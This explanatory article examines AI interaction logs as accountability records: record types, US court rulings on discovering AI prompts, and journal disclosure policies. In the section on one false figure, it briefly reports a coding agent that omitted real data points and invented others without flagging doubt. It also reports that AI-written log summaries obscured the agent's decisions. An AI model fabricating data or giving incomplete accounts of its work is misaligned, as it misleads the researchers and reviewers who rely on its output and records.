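# AI interaction logs as accountability records

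## What an AI interaction log records

An AI interaction log is a time-ordered record of what a person and an AI system sent each other, and of any actions the system took. The person sends prompts, which may be questions, instructions, pasted text or uploaded files. The system returns outputs, which may be prose, code, a table or an image. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude store these exchanges by default, so users can return to an old conversation. As people have given these systems real work, others have also taken an interest in the logs, including judges who doubt a citation in a legal brief, teachers marking essays, and auditors tracing where a number came from.

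Logs are longer for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent uses a tool by sending a tool call, a structured request to do something like open a file or run a program, and the tool returns a result. A session log records the prompts, replies, tool calls and results from one run. It can fill many pages even when the user described the task in one sentence.

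A full chat log contains the user's request and the AI's response, but usually not the state of the work before the request or what the user did with the answer. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (Taufer, Ng and colleagues, 2026) formally defines what a record of a single exchange would need to contain for anyone to explain it later. It treats the exchange as a step from one state of the work to the next, made through the user's request, the AI's response, and the user's assessment of that response. The assessment may be an explicit rating or simply the act of using or abandoning the answer. The paper also distinguishes the user's request from the prompt that reaches the model, because software in between often adds material the user never typed, such as the code on the screen or the last error message.

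An AI interaction log can omit what a user did between queries, which matters to anyone using the log to judge that person. Taufer and colleagues describe two hypothetical users who each consult an assistant a dozen times and leave nearly identical transcripts. One runs and repairs the code after every answer, while the other pastes answers in without trying anything. Their own classroom trial found no student who consistently did the latter. However, across 35 students and four programming assignments, there were 37 cases in which a student had access to the assistant and never used it. An empty AI log looks the same whether the student was coping or stuck. The researchers could tell the two apart only by whether the code the students had run produced an error, which is a rough proxy. Capturing this extra context added no more than 25 milliseconds to a request.

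### What accountability asks of a record

Much of the writing on accountability for algorithms starts from a definition that Bovens (2007) developed for European Union institutions in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. In this narrow sense, accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, such as a court, a superior, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face good or bad consequences. The consequences range from a fine to a damaged reputation. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, even if the forum never imposes any, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information.

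For a similar reason, Bovens does not equate accountability with transparency, which need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. An analyst who posts a chatbot conversation online has been transparent, but becomes accountable once a manager has the right to ask about the conversation and to act on the answer.

When an AI did part of the work, more than one actor may have to account for it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same steps (the forum requests information, discusses it and can impose a sanction) to tasks that people delegate to AI, with a responsible party such as the developer answering for the system. A log can help a company account to a regulator for how its product behaved, or help a user account to a court, a journal or an employer for the finished work. Kun also observes that discussions of accountable AI often leave out the debate between the actor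 and the forum. A log can supply information for that debate, but someone must also be available to answer questions about it.

The reviewer, meaning whoever reads a log to judge the work, has the role Bovens gives the forum and needs a record that meets four requirements. It has to be authentic, containing the words the person and the system actually exchanged. It has to be complete, including failed attempts, because an actor who can leave things out controls the explanation. It must be attributable to a person, so that someone can face the consequences. And it must be intelligible to this particular reviewer, who has to understand the record to question it.

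*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) gives an overlapping list of requirements for records of algorithmic systems in general: they should be relevant, accurate (which in the paper includes complete), proportionate and comprehensible. Proportionality is a useful addition because the tests can conflict. A log that includes everything may be too long to read and may contain a lot of information the reviewer has no reason to see. Attribution is less prominent in this list, but Olsen, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes it in the definition of accountability, which involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility".

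### Five grades of record

A reviewer may receive a single sentence or several megabytes of data. The smallest record is the disclosure statement, in which the author states that they used AI and for what. It accompanies the work, is easy to understand and usually has a name attached, but it leaves out the entire exchange, so it gives the reviewer nothing to check.

A list of prompts gives the reviewer only the user's half of the conversation. Here too, the user compiles and submits the record, often as an appendix. *LLMography* (Bousmah, 2026) proposes documenting AI conversations much as a bibliography documents reading. It points out that an appendix of prompts may show what the user asked without showing how the final text came about. Because the outputs are missing, a prompt like "make the second part shorter" means little to a reader who has never seen the second part.

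An exported transcript contains both sides of the conversation. The provider's software produces it at the user's request, and the user then holds the copy. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, users of personal accounts receive their chat history as a ZIP file, which can take up to seven days to arrive, and an export can't recover chats the user has already deleted. Members of a Business or Enterprise workspace can't export their chats themselves and must ask the workspace owner. The exported conversations are ordinary data files that anyone with access to them can read or change in a text editor.

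Many users send a shared link instead. The provider hosts the page, which makes the text harder to falsify. However, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link can cover one response rather than the whole conversation, and it is anonymous by default. A link from a personal account is also a snapshot that doesn't include later messages. Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* describes a snapshot for Claude with every message up to the moment of sharing. With either provider's link, the reviewer cannot tell whether there was a second conversation. Bousmah's prototype used an OpenAI model to rate 19 conversations by engineering students, and their final outputs averaged 77 out of 100 for traceability. The model rated only the text it received, and a sample report includes a warning that editing, truncation or partial sharing would make the analysis incomplete.

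The provider-side log is the copy on the company's own systems. The user cannot quietly rewrite it, and it may include conversations the user would rather not mention, so it is a more authentic and complete record than anything the user hands over. Its weakness is that it may be deleted. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat the user deletes disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal obligations and chats already separated from the account. Temporary chats stay out of the user's history unless the user saves them, and OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

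Employers can have their own access to this log. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes an append-only log for Enterprise and Edu workspaces, which means new entries can be added but old ones are never changed. OpenAI retains it for 30 days, so an employer who wants a longer record has to keep downloading it.

Some corporate logs omit the text of conversations. Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot assistants list the user, the time, the application, the files that Copilot opened and the name of the model, but identify each prompt and response only by a number. In its guidance on Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, Microsoft warns that the audit log contains a thread ID instead of the text, and that a separate product then tries to retrieve the text. From such a record alone, a reviewer could establish that a named employee used Copilot at 10:14, but not what the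 employee asked or how Copilot answered.

The agent session log is the most detailed of the five and can be the least protected. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, writes a transcript to the user's own machine that includes everything that passes through a tool, such as file contents and command output. Anthropic describes these transcripts as plain-text files, and the software deletes them after 30 days by default. The user can shorten that period, delete a project's transcripts with one command, or stop the software from writing them. Anthropic also keeps a copy of commercial customers' transcripts for 30 days as standard, although enterprise customers can arrange for zero retention. Making a session log tamper-evident, so that a reviewer can detect later changes, requires additional techniques.

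Long logs are also hard to review. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used coding agents at Idaho National Laboratory to build two test cases for TMAP8, a program that simulates tritium movement in fusion energy systems. They kept the raw session logs with the code. One case took about 70 commits, or saved sets of changes. AI-written summaries were meant to make the logs readable, but the researchers found that these abbreviated or obscured the agent's decisions "in notable ways", so a reviewer who reads only the summary has something closer to a long disclosure statement than to a log.

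### One false figure, five records

Suppose an analyst in a city housing department uploads a report to a chatbot on Monday and asks for a one-page memo. The report gives the share of vacant rental homes as 4.7 percent, but the memo gives it as 7.4 percent. The analyst signs the memo on Tuesday, the director acts on it, and some weeks later a colleague spots the mistake. The analyst may have typed the wrong figure in the prompt, the chatbot may have introduced it in the draft, or the analyst may have introduced it while editing. A reviewer wants to know which of these happened and whether the analyst had any reason to notice the error.

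| Record | What the reviewer learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | The analyst used a chatbot to draft the memo | Where 7.4 came from, and when |
| List of prompts | The analyst asked for the rate "in the attached report" and, if the list is complete, never typed 7.4 | Whether 7.4 was in the draft or came in afterwards |
| Exported transcript | The draft had 7.4 in it, with a note that one table was hard to read | Whether the analyst cut or altered anything before handing the transcript over |
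| Provider-side log | The same text with times attached, plus a second chat, since deleted, in which the analyst asked whether 7.4 looked high | Whether the deleted chat still exists weeks later; who was at the keyboard |
| Agent session log, had the analyst used an agent | The agent opened the report, received 4.7, and wrote 7.4 into the memo at 15:12 on Monday | Whether the analyst read the memo against the report before signing |

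With only a disclosure statement or a list of prompts, the reviewer cannot establish that the chatbot made the mistake. The transcript shows where the mistake occurred, if the reviewer trusts it, but the note about the table is then awkward for the analyst. The deleted chat would be more awkward. With the session log, the reviewer can narrow the error to the step between reading the report and writing the memo. None of the five records what the analyst did away from the screen, and a director would probably most like to know whether anyone opened the report on Tuesday.

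Something similar happened in the Idaho project. The researchers asked an agent to read data points off a published graph, and it left some out and made others up without expressing any doubt. They ended up doing the job by hand. Bhave and colleagues hold that the person who directs the work is its author and is responsible for all of it, however much the agent produced. On that view, the analyst is responsible for the 7.4 percent because they signed. The log bears only on whether the analyst was careless or had little chance of catching the error.

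### How a recording rule changes the work

The department could try to fill the gap by requiring analysts to log every figure they check. Chappidi and colleagues call this an active measure because it needs human input, unlike passive measures, in which software records events automatically. They argue that such rules change the work they are meant to document, and so also change what anyone can later oversee.

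They build on a theory of "capture" that Agre published in 1993. Before a computer can track an activity, somebody has to break it into units and decide how the units may combine. The organisation then gets people to work in those units, installs tools to record them, and stores and analyses the data. Anything that doesn't fit the units goes unrecorded. Accountability capture is this process occurring where an organisation keeps records to account for its algorithmic systems. In their example of office attendance, employers came to treat badge swipes as presence at work, and some employees responded by swiping in and going home again. Amazon then redefined a visit as a stay of at least two hours. A box marked "figures checked" would likewise give the housing department a record of ticks, and only some of them would mean that someone had checked the figures.

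To find out how common this record-keeping is, Chappidi and colleagues recruited 400 professionals with software development experience through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They screened them for work with algorithmic systems and stopped once 100 people from 21 countries had completed the full survey. Of these, 87 percent reported that their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 47 percent said that it also kept some records by hand. Fifty-eight respondents agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the change was for the better. Some 22 percent had seen employees change their behaviour, in many cases by documenting more carefully.

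Twenty-three respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues who made mass changes to data so that it met their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. Performance monitoring probably explains this resistance, since 47 percent said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, compared with 31 percent who cited legal and regulatory compliance.

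These are the impressions of 100 paid volunteers, most with five years' experience or less, and they concern algorithmic systems of all kinds, from hiring to logistics, rather than conversations with chatbots. They can't be used to estimate a rate of evasion, but they are some evidence that keeping records changes the work being recorded. Only 15 percent of respondents thought their organisation was failing to record something it should. This is weak evidence that the records are complete, because people who have arranged their work around a set of records are not well placed to see what those records omit.

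## Court rules on keeping and producing AI prompts

A lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot may have to certify to the court that they used it, may have to keep the prompts, and may later have to hand them to the other side. These duties come from different rules and give a reviewer different things to look at. US judges impose the duties to certify and to keep prompts mainly through standing orders, which set ground rules for every case a particular judge hears. The duty to hand over a log comes from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant material, and it can apply to people whose judge has never issued an order about AI.

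### Certifying AI use and keeping the prompts

According to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 New York case prompted several early orders, after a judge sanctioned two personal injury lawyers over an AI-generated brief with fake citations. A typical order asks lawyers for a certificate. In Colorado, Judge S. Kato Crews has lawyers certify with many motions either that AI drafted none of the text or that a person checked any text it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Judge James Soto in Arizona also asks for the name of the program and the page and line numbers of the text it drafted. These certificates disclose AI use and make the lawyer answerable for false citations, which a judge can discover without a log by looking up the cases.

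Magistrate Judge Peter Kang of the Northern District of California required more in his standing order of July 2023. (Magistrate judges handle much of the pretrial work in federal cases, and a district judge can overturn their rulings.) Lawyers had to label any document that AI had helped draft, and keep records good enough to identify the AI-drafted passages if the court asked. They also had to be able to prove that they had followed the order, including its rules on confidential material, "such as by keeping records of all prompts or inquiries". Prompt records are only an example, so a lawyer could in principle offer other proof.

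In November 2023, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the same district made lawyers in her cases responsible for keeping records of all prompts in case they become relevant, without that flexibility. A third judge there, Rita Lin, requires only that lawyers personally confirm the accuracy of AI research. The records a lawyer in northern California must keep therefore depend on which judge gets the case.

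Martínez-Olguín's order doesn't mention outputs, so a lawyer could comply with only a list of prompts. Kang's order requires slightly more, because a record that identifies the AI-drafted passages has to preserve some trace of the output.

Other judges have withdrawn or rejected special rules on AI. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois withdrew a standing order on generative AI almost a year after issuing it. He told a panel at an American Bar Association meeting that the order was no longer necessary and was slightly burdensome, Law360 reported. Lawyers in that court are still bound by Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which makes whoever signs a filing responsible for it, whatever software they used. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule and decided against it.

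Florida and New York took a similar approach in June 2026. *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, describes a new Florida rule under which anyone who signs a court filing represents that the legal authorities in it exist and that the citations are accurate. Penalties range up to dismissal of the case. The rule doesn't require anyone to disclose AI use, and a companion order supersedes local disclosure orders across the state. New York's Part 161 also emphasizes checking and, according to Midpage's *AI on Trial in New York*, doesn't require disclosure either.

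Certification is still common elsewhere. In July 2026, Ropes & Gray's online tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, listed 161 entries that require disclosure or verification and 402 that suggest caution. It has no category for orders to keep prompts, probably because there are few of them. Under most of these rules, lawyers are accountable through their signatures, and the log matters only if someone requests it in discovery.

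### What discovery reaches

A party to a US civil case must produce relevant material that it controls, even if another company stores it. According to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026), a chatbot user who can log in and export a chat history controls it, so an opponent can demand the relevant parts.

Two protections can allow a party to withhold a log from its opponent. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation, which an opponent can normally get only by showing a substantial need. Courts give stronger protection to opinion work product, which reveals mental impressions or legal theories.

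The protections also differ in how a person loses them. A client who shares a privileged communication with almost any outsider gives up the privilege, but work product stays protected unless its owner discloses it to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. Much of the argument about AI prompts concerns this difference, because users of commercial chatbots send every prompt to an outside company.

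Neither protection covers someone who used a chatbot for routine work. The housing analyst in the earlier example wanted a memo, with no lawyer involved and no lawsuit expected. If a landlord later sued the city over the false vacancy rate, the chat would be open to discovery, much like an ordinary e-mail. Courts have disagreed mostly about people who were already preparing for a legal dispute.

### Lawyers, and a defendant acting alone

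Lawyers' own prompts get the most protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit, OpenAI asked for the prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had used to test ChatGPT. A magistrate judge ordered the plaintiffs to produce them all, reasoning that OpenAI was asking for facts. The district judge reversed that order in August 2024, Colorado Lawyer recounts, because the lawyers had written the prompts and the prompts contained their opinions about how to question ChatGPT. The prompts behind the examples in the plaintiffs' complaint remained discoverable. A second court made the same distinction in *Concord v. Anthropic*.

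In *United States v. Heppner*, prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding a company's investors out of more than $150 million. Knowing he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers had not told him to use Claude, although he had shared the results with them.

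In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read the documents, and noted that no US court appeared to have faced the question before. The claim of attorney-client privilege failed because Claude is not a lawyer and because the exchanges were not confidential. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, the company collected users' inputs and outputs, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. The judge found it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice. If his lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent, as some outside professionals do. But he had acted on his own, and when prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it could not do so formally. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them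 privileged.

Rakoff refused work-product protection even assuming that Heppner had been preparing for litigation. He reasoned that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, so it covers what lawyers prepare or ask others to prepare. Heppner's reports did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he wrote them, although they later affected it.

### People representing themselves

Rakoff announced that decision from the bench on 10 February 2026. The same day, Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge in Michigan, reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment discrimination case, and the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. She replied that they "cannot discover what I think", as quoted in *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*.

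Patti denied the request, agreeing that it sought her mental impressions. AI programs "are tools, not persons", he wrote, so putting material into one does not disclose it to an adversary. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work-Product Protection* also quotes his warning that a contrary rule "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment". This reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants to use logs to hold people to account, because the case for keeping a log private gets stronger as the log reveals more about how a litigant thought.

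In March a Colorado magistrate judge set out the argument more fully in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026). The judge began with the text of Rule 26(b)(3), which protects documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative". A 1970 amendment had extended the rule beyond lawyers' own work, and Archie Morgan, who was suing V2X, his former employer, without a lawyer, was both party and advocate. The judge accepted that AI companies collect what users type, but reasoned that e-mail providers do too, and people who use e-mail do not give up all expectation of privacy. The AI company's possession of the text also made it no more likely that V2X would get it, unless someone used legal process.

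Morgan still had to name the AI tools he had used with V2X's confidential information. He had argued that his choice of software would reveal his strategy, but he could not explain how. Dominguez Braswell also barred both sides from putting confidential material into an AI system unless the provider's contract forbids training on it, limits disclosure to third parties and lets the user delete it on request. Anyone relying on such a contract must keep written documentation of its terms. The judge acknowledged that this rules out most free and low-cost tools and puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. The deletion requirement is also in tension with orders like Martínez-Olguín's. A lawyer bound by both would need to keep a separate copy of each prompt before removing the confidential text from the provider's system.

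In April a New Mexico court adopted Morgan's reasoning in *Tym v. Cerno*, but "at this time and for this case only", according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*. The court held that if the plaintiff had used AI to prepare his filings, work-product protection would cover those exchanges. In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, however, a plaintiff representing herself kept ChatGPT open while the airline's lawyers questioned her under oath. When they asked whether she was typing into it, she claimed attorney-client privilege. The court pointed out that she had no attorney and barred her from using AI to help with her answers.

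### Whether Heppner and Warner can both be right

Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) argues that Heppner and Warner are consistent because both courts applied old principles to different facts. That reading resolves much of the apparent conflict. Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy to reject attorney-client privilege, which requires confidentiality. Patti was ruling on work product, which a person can share with an outsider without losing protection. A company's right to read the chats can therefore defeat a privilege claim without defeating a work-product claim. Heppner's adversary was also the government, and Midpage points out that a policy allowing disclosure to government authorities may make the material more likely to reach that adversary.

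The rulings are harder to reconcile on who can create work product. Dominguez Braswell distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case, so the civil rule protecting a party's own documents didn't apply, and because Heppner had a lawyer but acted independently of him. Yet Rakoff expressly disagreed with an earlier civil ruling, *Shih v. Petal Card*, which had protected a plaintiff's own communications without proof that a lawyer had directed them. His view of the doctrine would deny protection to the same material in a civil case. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) called his refusal of work-product protection surprising.

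A Texas ruling in June made the conflict clearer. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, the user was a non-lawyer acting for a company that had lawyers. Judge Grant Dorfman read the ChatGPT conversations in private and, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), held that such conversations can qualify as work product under Texas rules. He protected most of them but made the company identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT. Baker Donelson suggests that the critical distinction for courts is whether the user is also the advocate, but this doesn't explain *Tate*, where the user was not the advocate and most of the conversations were still protected. Texas has its own broad work-product rule, so the two results can coexist in law, but their reasoning is hard to reconcile. No appeals court had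 reviewed any of these rulings when Baker Donelson surveyed them in the summer of 2026.

The underlying dispute is about what a chatbot is. *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor*, by Bridget Mary McCormack and Shlomo Klapper in the *Sedona Conference Journal*, criticises Rakoff's ruling on privilege, while the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends him. Typing into a chatbot resembles making notes in an online word processor if the chatbot is only software, but it means telling an outsider if the chatbot is an interlocutor. Rakoff answered that the comparison with a word processor would not help Heppner, because using one isn't privileged either. That reasoning works for attorney-client privilege, which requires communication with a lawyer, but it does much less to explain why a litigant's own notes should lose work-product protection.

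Britain's Upper Tribunal has taken an even stricter view of consumer tools. In a November 2025 decision listed in Charlotin's database of rulings, it observed that lawyers who put client letters into a tool such as ChatGPT place them in the public domain and waive privilege. It thought that closed tools, such as Microsoft Copilot, avoided this problem.

### An expert witness's prompts

A litigant's preparation stays private, but an expert asks the court to rely on a conclusion, so the other side is entitled to test how the expert reached it. *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* raised the question of whether that entitlement covers the expert's AI prompts.

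The foundation is suing Shell and other companies, arguing that they failed to prepare a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, for climate change. Its expert is Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science. Oreskes and a research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI models on a Microsoft cloud server to narrow Shell's documents down to a set worth studying. In her report, Oreskes disclosed certain search terms and the use of AI, but Shell also wanted the prompts and outputs.

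On 18 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish sided with Shell. He wrote that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery", and the way Oreskes had narrowed the documents was part of her methodology. The two sides had agreed to exempt experts' notes from discovery, but he didn't think the agreement clearly covered prompts. The foundation also maintained that Oreskes had used search terms, not prompts, and that those terms had already been produced. But Kaurov had used the word "prompt" in a sworn declaration, which was enough to make Farrish doubt the foundation's account. He ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts or state under oath that none existed, with sanctions if the statement proved false.

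Oreskes had testified that the AI only sifted documents by keyword, that she reviewed every document it found, and that it generated nothing in her report. ACEDS replies that a language model has no separate mode for search terms. Software has to send it an instruction, such as to read a document and decide whether it discusses sea-level rise, and the keyword is only part of that instruction. The wording of the instruction, and each later revision, can change which documents the model selects. This is a good reason to want more than a list of keywords. Farrish's order, however, rested on the conflict between the foundation's statements and Kaurov's declaration, and did not settle the technical question.

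The foundation objected, and District Judge Vernon Oliver stayed the order on 3 June. The foundation's main arguments, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026), are that a narrower rule governs what experts must disclose, that its agreement with Shell protects this kind of research material, and that Shell never served a formal request for the prompts. The last argument could let Oliver cancel the order without deciding whether prompts are part of an expert's method. Shell replied that "AI is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules", as reported in eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay* (2026). Oliver had still not ruled on the objection in July, when the law firm Dechert summarised the arguments.

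Shell may receive little even if it wins. Kaurov declared in December 2025 that "I did not export or preserve a complete native prompt/output log", and the foundation now says that no log exists in any form. ACEDS argues that the foundation must at least ask Microsoft, which may keep prompts for a time to monitor abuse. If Microsoft has no copies either, the dispute could shift from what the foundation must hand over to whether it should have kept the prompts.

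### Prompts that select documents

Litigation teams also use AI to decide which documents to give the other side. A badly worded prompt could accidentally keep important evidence out of a case. Lawyers have had a similar worry about technology-assisted review, an older method in which software learns from a sample of human decisions and ranks the remaining documents by likely relevance.

In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, the parties agreed on rules for keeping and disclosing AI prompts. Authors are suing Cerebras, an AI chip company, over pirated books that they allege it used to train its language models. The case is before Martínez-Olguín, whose standing order already requires lawyers to keep their prompts. In July 2026 Magistrate Judge Robert Illman approved a protocol under which a side that uses AI to select documents must also show its opponent the prompts, the model version and the settings.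 Twigger explains in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that if that side changes a prompt, it must send the change within three business days, marked up against the old version. It must also keep logs of how the prompts developed. A side can withhold a proprietary prompt, but it must list the prompt and let opposing lawyers inspect it in confidence.

The protocol also requires a check on the results. The reviewing side draws a random sample from the documents the AI rejected, and people look for relevant ones that it missed. The share of the sample that is relevant is called the elusion rate. If it exceeds 3 percent, the sides must meet and take corrective measures. The sample must be large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95 percent confidence. For a large collection, the usual formula for the sample size is 1.96² × 0.25 / *e*², where *e*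 is the margin of error. This gives about 2,400 documents, compared with about 385 for a margin of five points. Even within the 3 percent limit, the AI could miss about 3,000 relevant documents among 100,000 it rejected.

The prompts and the sample give the opponent the instructions and a measure of how well they worked, which is more than most reviewers of AI-assisted work see. Twigger, a discovery lawyer, says she would never have agreed to this and that the federal rules didn't require it. She guesses that the lawyers wanted to avoid repeated court fights. Cerebras's law firm also represents OpenAI, which has lost many such fights in its own copyright cases.

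Without an agreement, the requesting side may get much less. A week earlier, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the same district refused to make LinkedIn disclose quality measurements from its AI review. LinkedIn had applied 25 search strings, then used Relativity aiR to judge which of the remaining documents it had to produce. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs first had to point to a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. That requirement protects companies from open-ended audits, but plaintiffs must look for missing documents without the measurements that might reveal them. The law is not settled. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* notes that courts have sometimes ordered more disclosure about technology-assisted review, and that another judge in the district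 required a producing party to hand over a sample on 2 July.

### Logs held by the provider

News organisations and other copyright owners suing OpenAI in New York have made the largest demand for chat logs so far, seeking them from the company rather than from users. They wanted to see what ChatGPT had produced for its users. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that it would have to keep billions of conversations, even though users expected deleted chats to disappear. The district judge upheld the order.

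Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations, including prompts and outputs, after removing information that identified the users. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds because the users were not parties to the case. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* reports that OpenAI also argued that the logs were generally irrelevant and the demand disproportionate to the needs of the case. Wang rejected these arguments and, in December 2025, refused to pause production. The district court upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI holds tens of billions of such logs, so the sample is a small fraction of one percent.

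According to Rakoff's later summary in Heppner, the court decided that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that they "voluntarily disclosed" to OpenAI and that the company "retains in the normal course of its business". This reasoning is less convincing for a chat that a user deleted and OpenAI kept only because of Wang's preservation order. It is also hard to reconcile with Dominguez Braswell's view, two months later, that people can reasonably expect some privacy when they use these tools. However, the copyright plaintiffs want the logs as evidence of what OpenAI's product does, and the sample doesn't identify the users, whereas in Morgan's case the opponent was trying to find out about one known person.

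Getting a particular person's chats from the provider is harder. An article in Colorado Lawyer argues that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, probably bars AI companies from disclosing the contents of users' chats in response to a civil subpoena. The Act has exceptions for criminal investigations but none for civil discovery. No reported decision had squarely settled whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a protected communication. The article advises lawyers to demand the log from the user instead of the provider.

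In *Assini v Hayward*, a New York business dispute, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for everything that John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had typed, uploaded or received while preparing his court papers. Fischer (2026) quashed the subpoena on 4 June. According to Midpage, the judge followed Morgan rather than Heppner and treated the material as work product, but warned Recchio that his use of AI could not go "unfettered" if it frustrated the litigation.

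The Stored Communications Act also came up in lawsuits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province and victims' families are suing OpenAI for negligence in California, and the company cited the Act when it asked the court to seal the shooter's ChatGPT conversations. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused, allowing only narrow redactions. OpenAI had banned one of the shooter's accounts for violent content in June 2025, but a second account stayed active. The families can therefore use the logs to ask what the company knew and how it responded.

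## AI transcripts submitted with papers and coursework

Journals can refuse to publish a paper submitted without an AI log, and teachers can refuse to mark an assignment without one, but neither can compel anyone to hand over a log as a court can. Few journals refuse papers for this reason. Most ask authors for a disclosure statement, some reserve the right to see prompts and outputs, and at least one publisher wants every AI conversation included as an appendix. Classroom rules vary even more, sometimes within a single course.

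### What journals ask authors for

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026. In *Use of AI by Authors*, the committee asks authors to describe in both the cover letter and the paper how they used AI. Journals may treat a failure to disclose this as misconduct in some circumstances. The committee doesn't ask for prompts or outputs.

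Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* supplies a template for a declaration of a sentence or two, in which authors name the tool, give their reason for using it, and state that they reviewed the result and take full responsibility for it. Basic grammar and spelling checks don't need a declaration, but substantive changes to sentence structure or the organisation of a passage do. Elsevier also advises authors to keep a separate record, which readers don't see, and to be able to produce documentation if an editor asks. This record may include logs, saved prompts and outputs, and drafts with tracked changes.

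The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* allows the society's journals to ask authors for their prompts and outputs, and to reject a submission if the authors can't supply them. Authors may use AI in writing only to improve readability and language, and may not use it to draw scientific conclusions. Prompts are useful evidence for enforcing that rule because they show what kind of help the author requested.

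JMIR Publications, which publishes the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, asks authors for the most documentation. It asks them to keep their complete prompts, responses and transcripts, and to submit every AI conversation they used in preparing the manuscript as an appendix, so that reviewers and readers can judge how much the AI contributed. Since October 2026, authors have also had to answer a dedicated question about AI whenever they submit or resubmit. Editors can still request prompts and responses, though they would seldom need to if every author submitted the full appendix.

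Suppose a medical researcher asks a chatbot to polish the discussion section of a paper, and the new draft changes "was associated with fewer deaths" to "reduced deaths". From the kind of statement ICMJE and Elsevier require, the editor learns that the author used a chatbot to improve the language. The editor may notice that the data don't support the stronger claim, but can't tell how it got there. At a Royal Society journal, the editor could ask for the exchange and see that the chatbot made the change when asked to polish the section. At a JMIR journal, reviewers could see this without asking, and so could readers after publication.

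In all these cases the author compiles the record and could leave out a second conversation. A journal may also ask for prompts many months after the author wrote the text, by which time the author may have deleted the chat.

### How often authors disclose

Very few published papers disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals ranked in the top quarter of their fields. About 70 percent had an AI policy by January 2025, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. They estimate that AI-assisted writing was still about 40 times as common as disclosure in that quarter.

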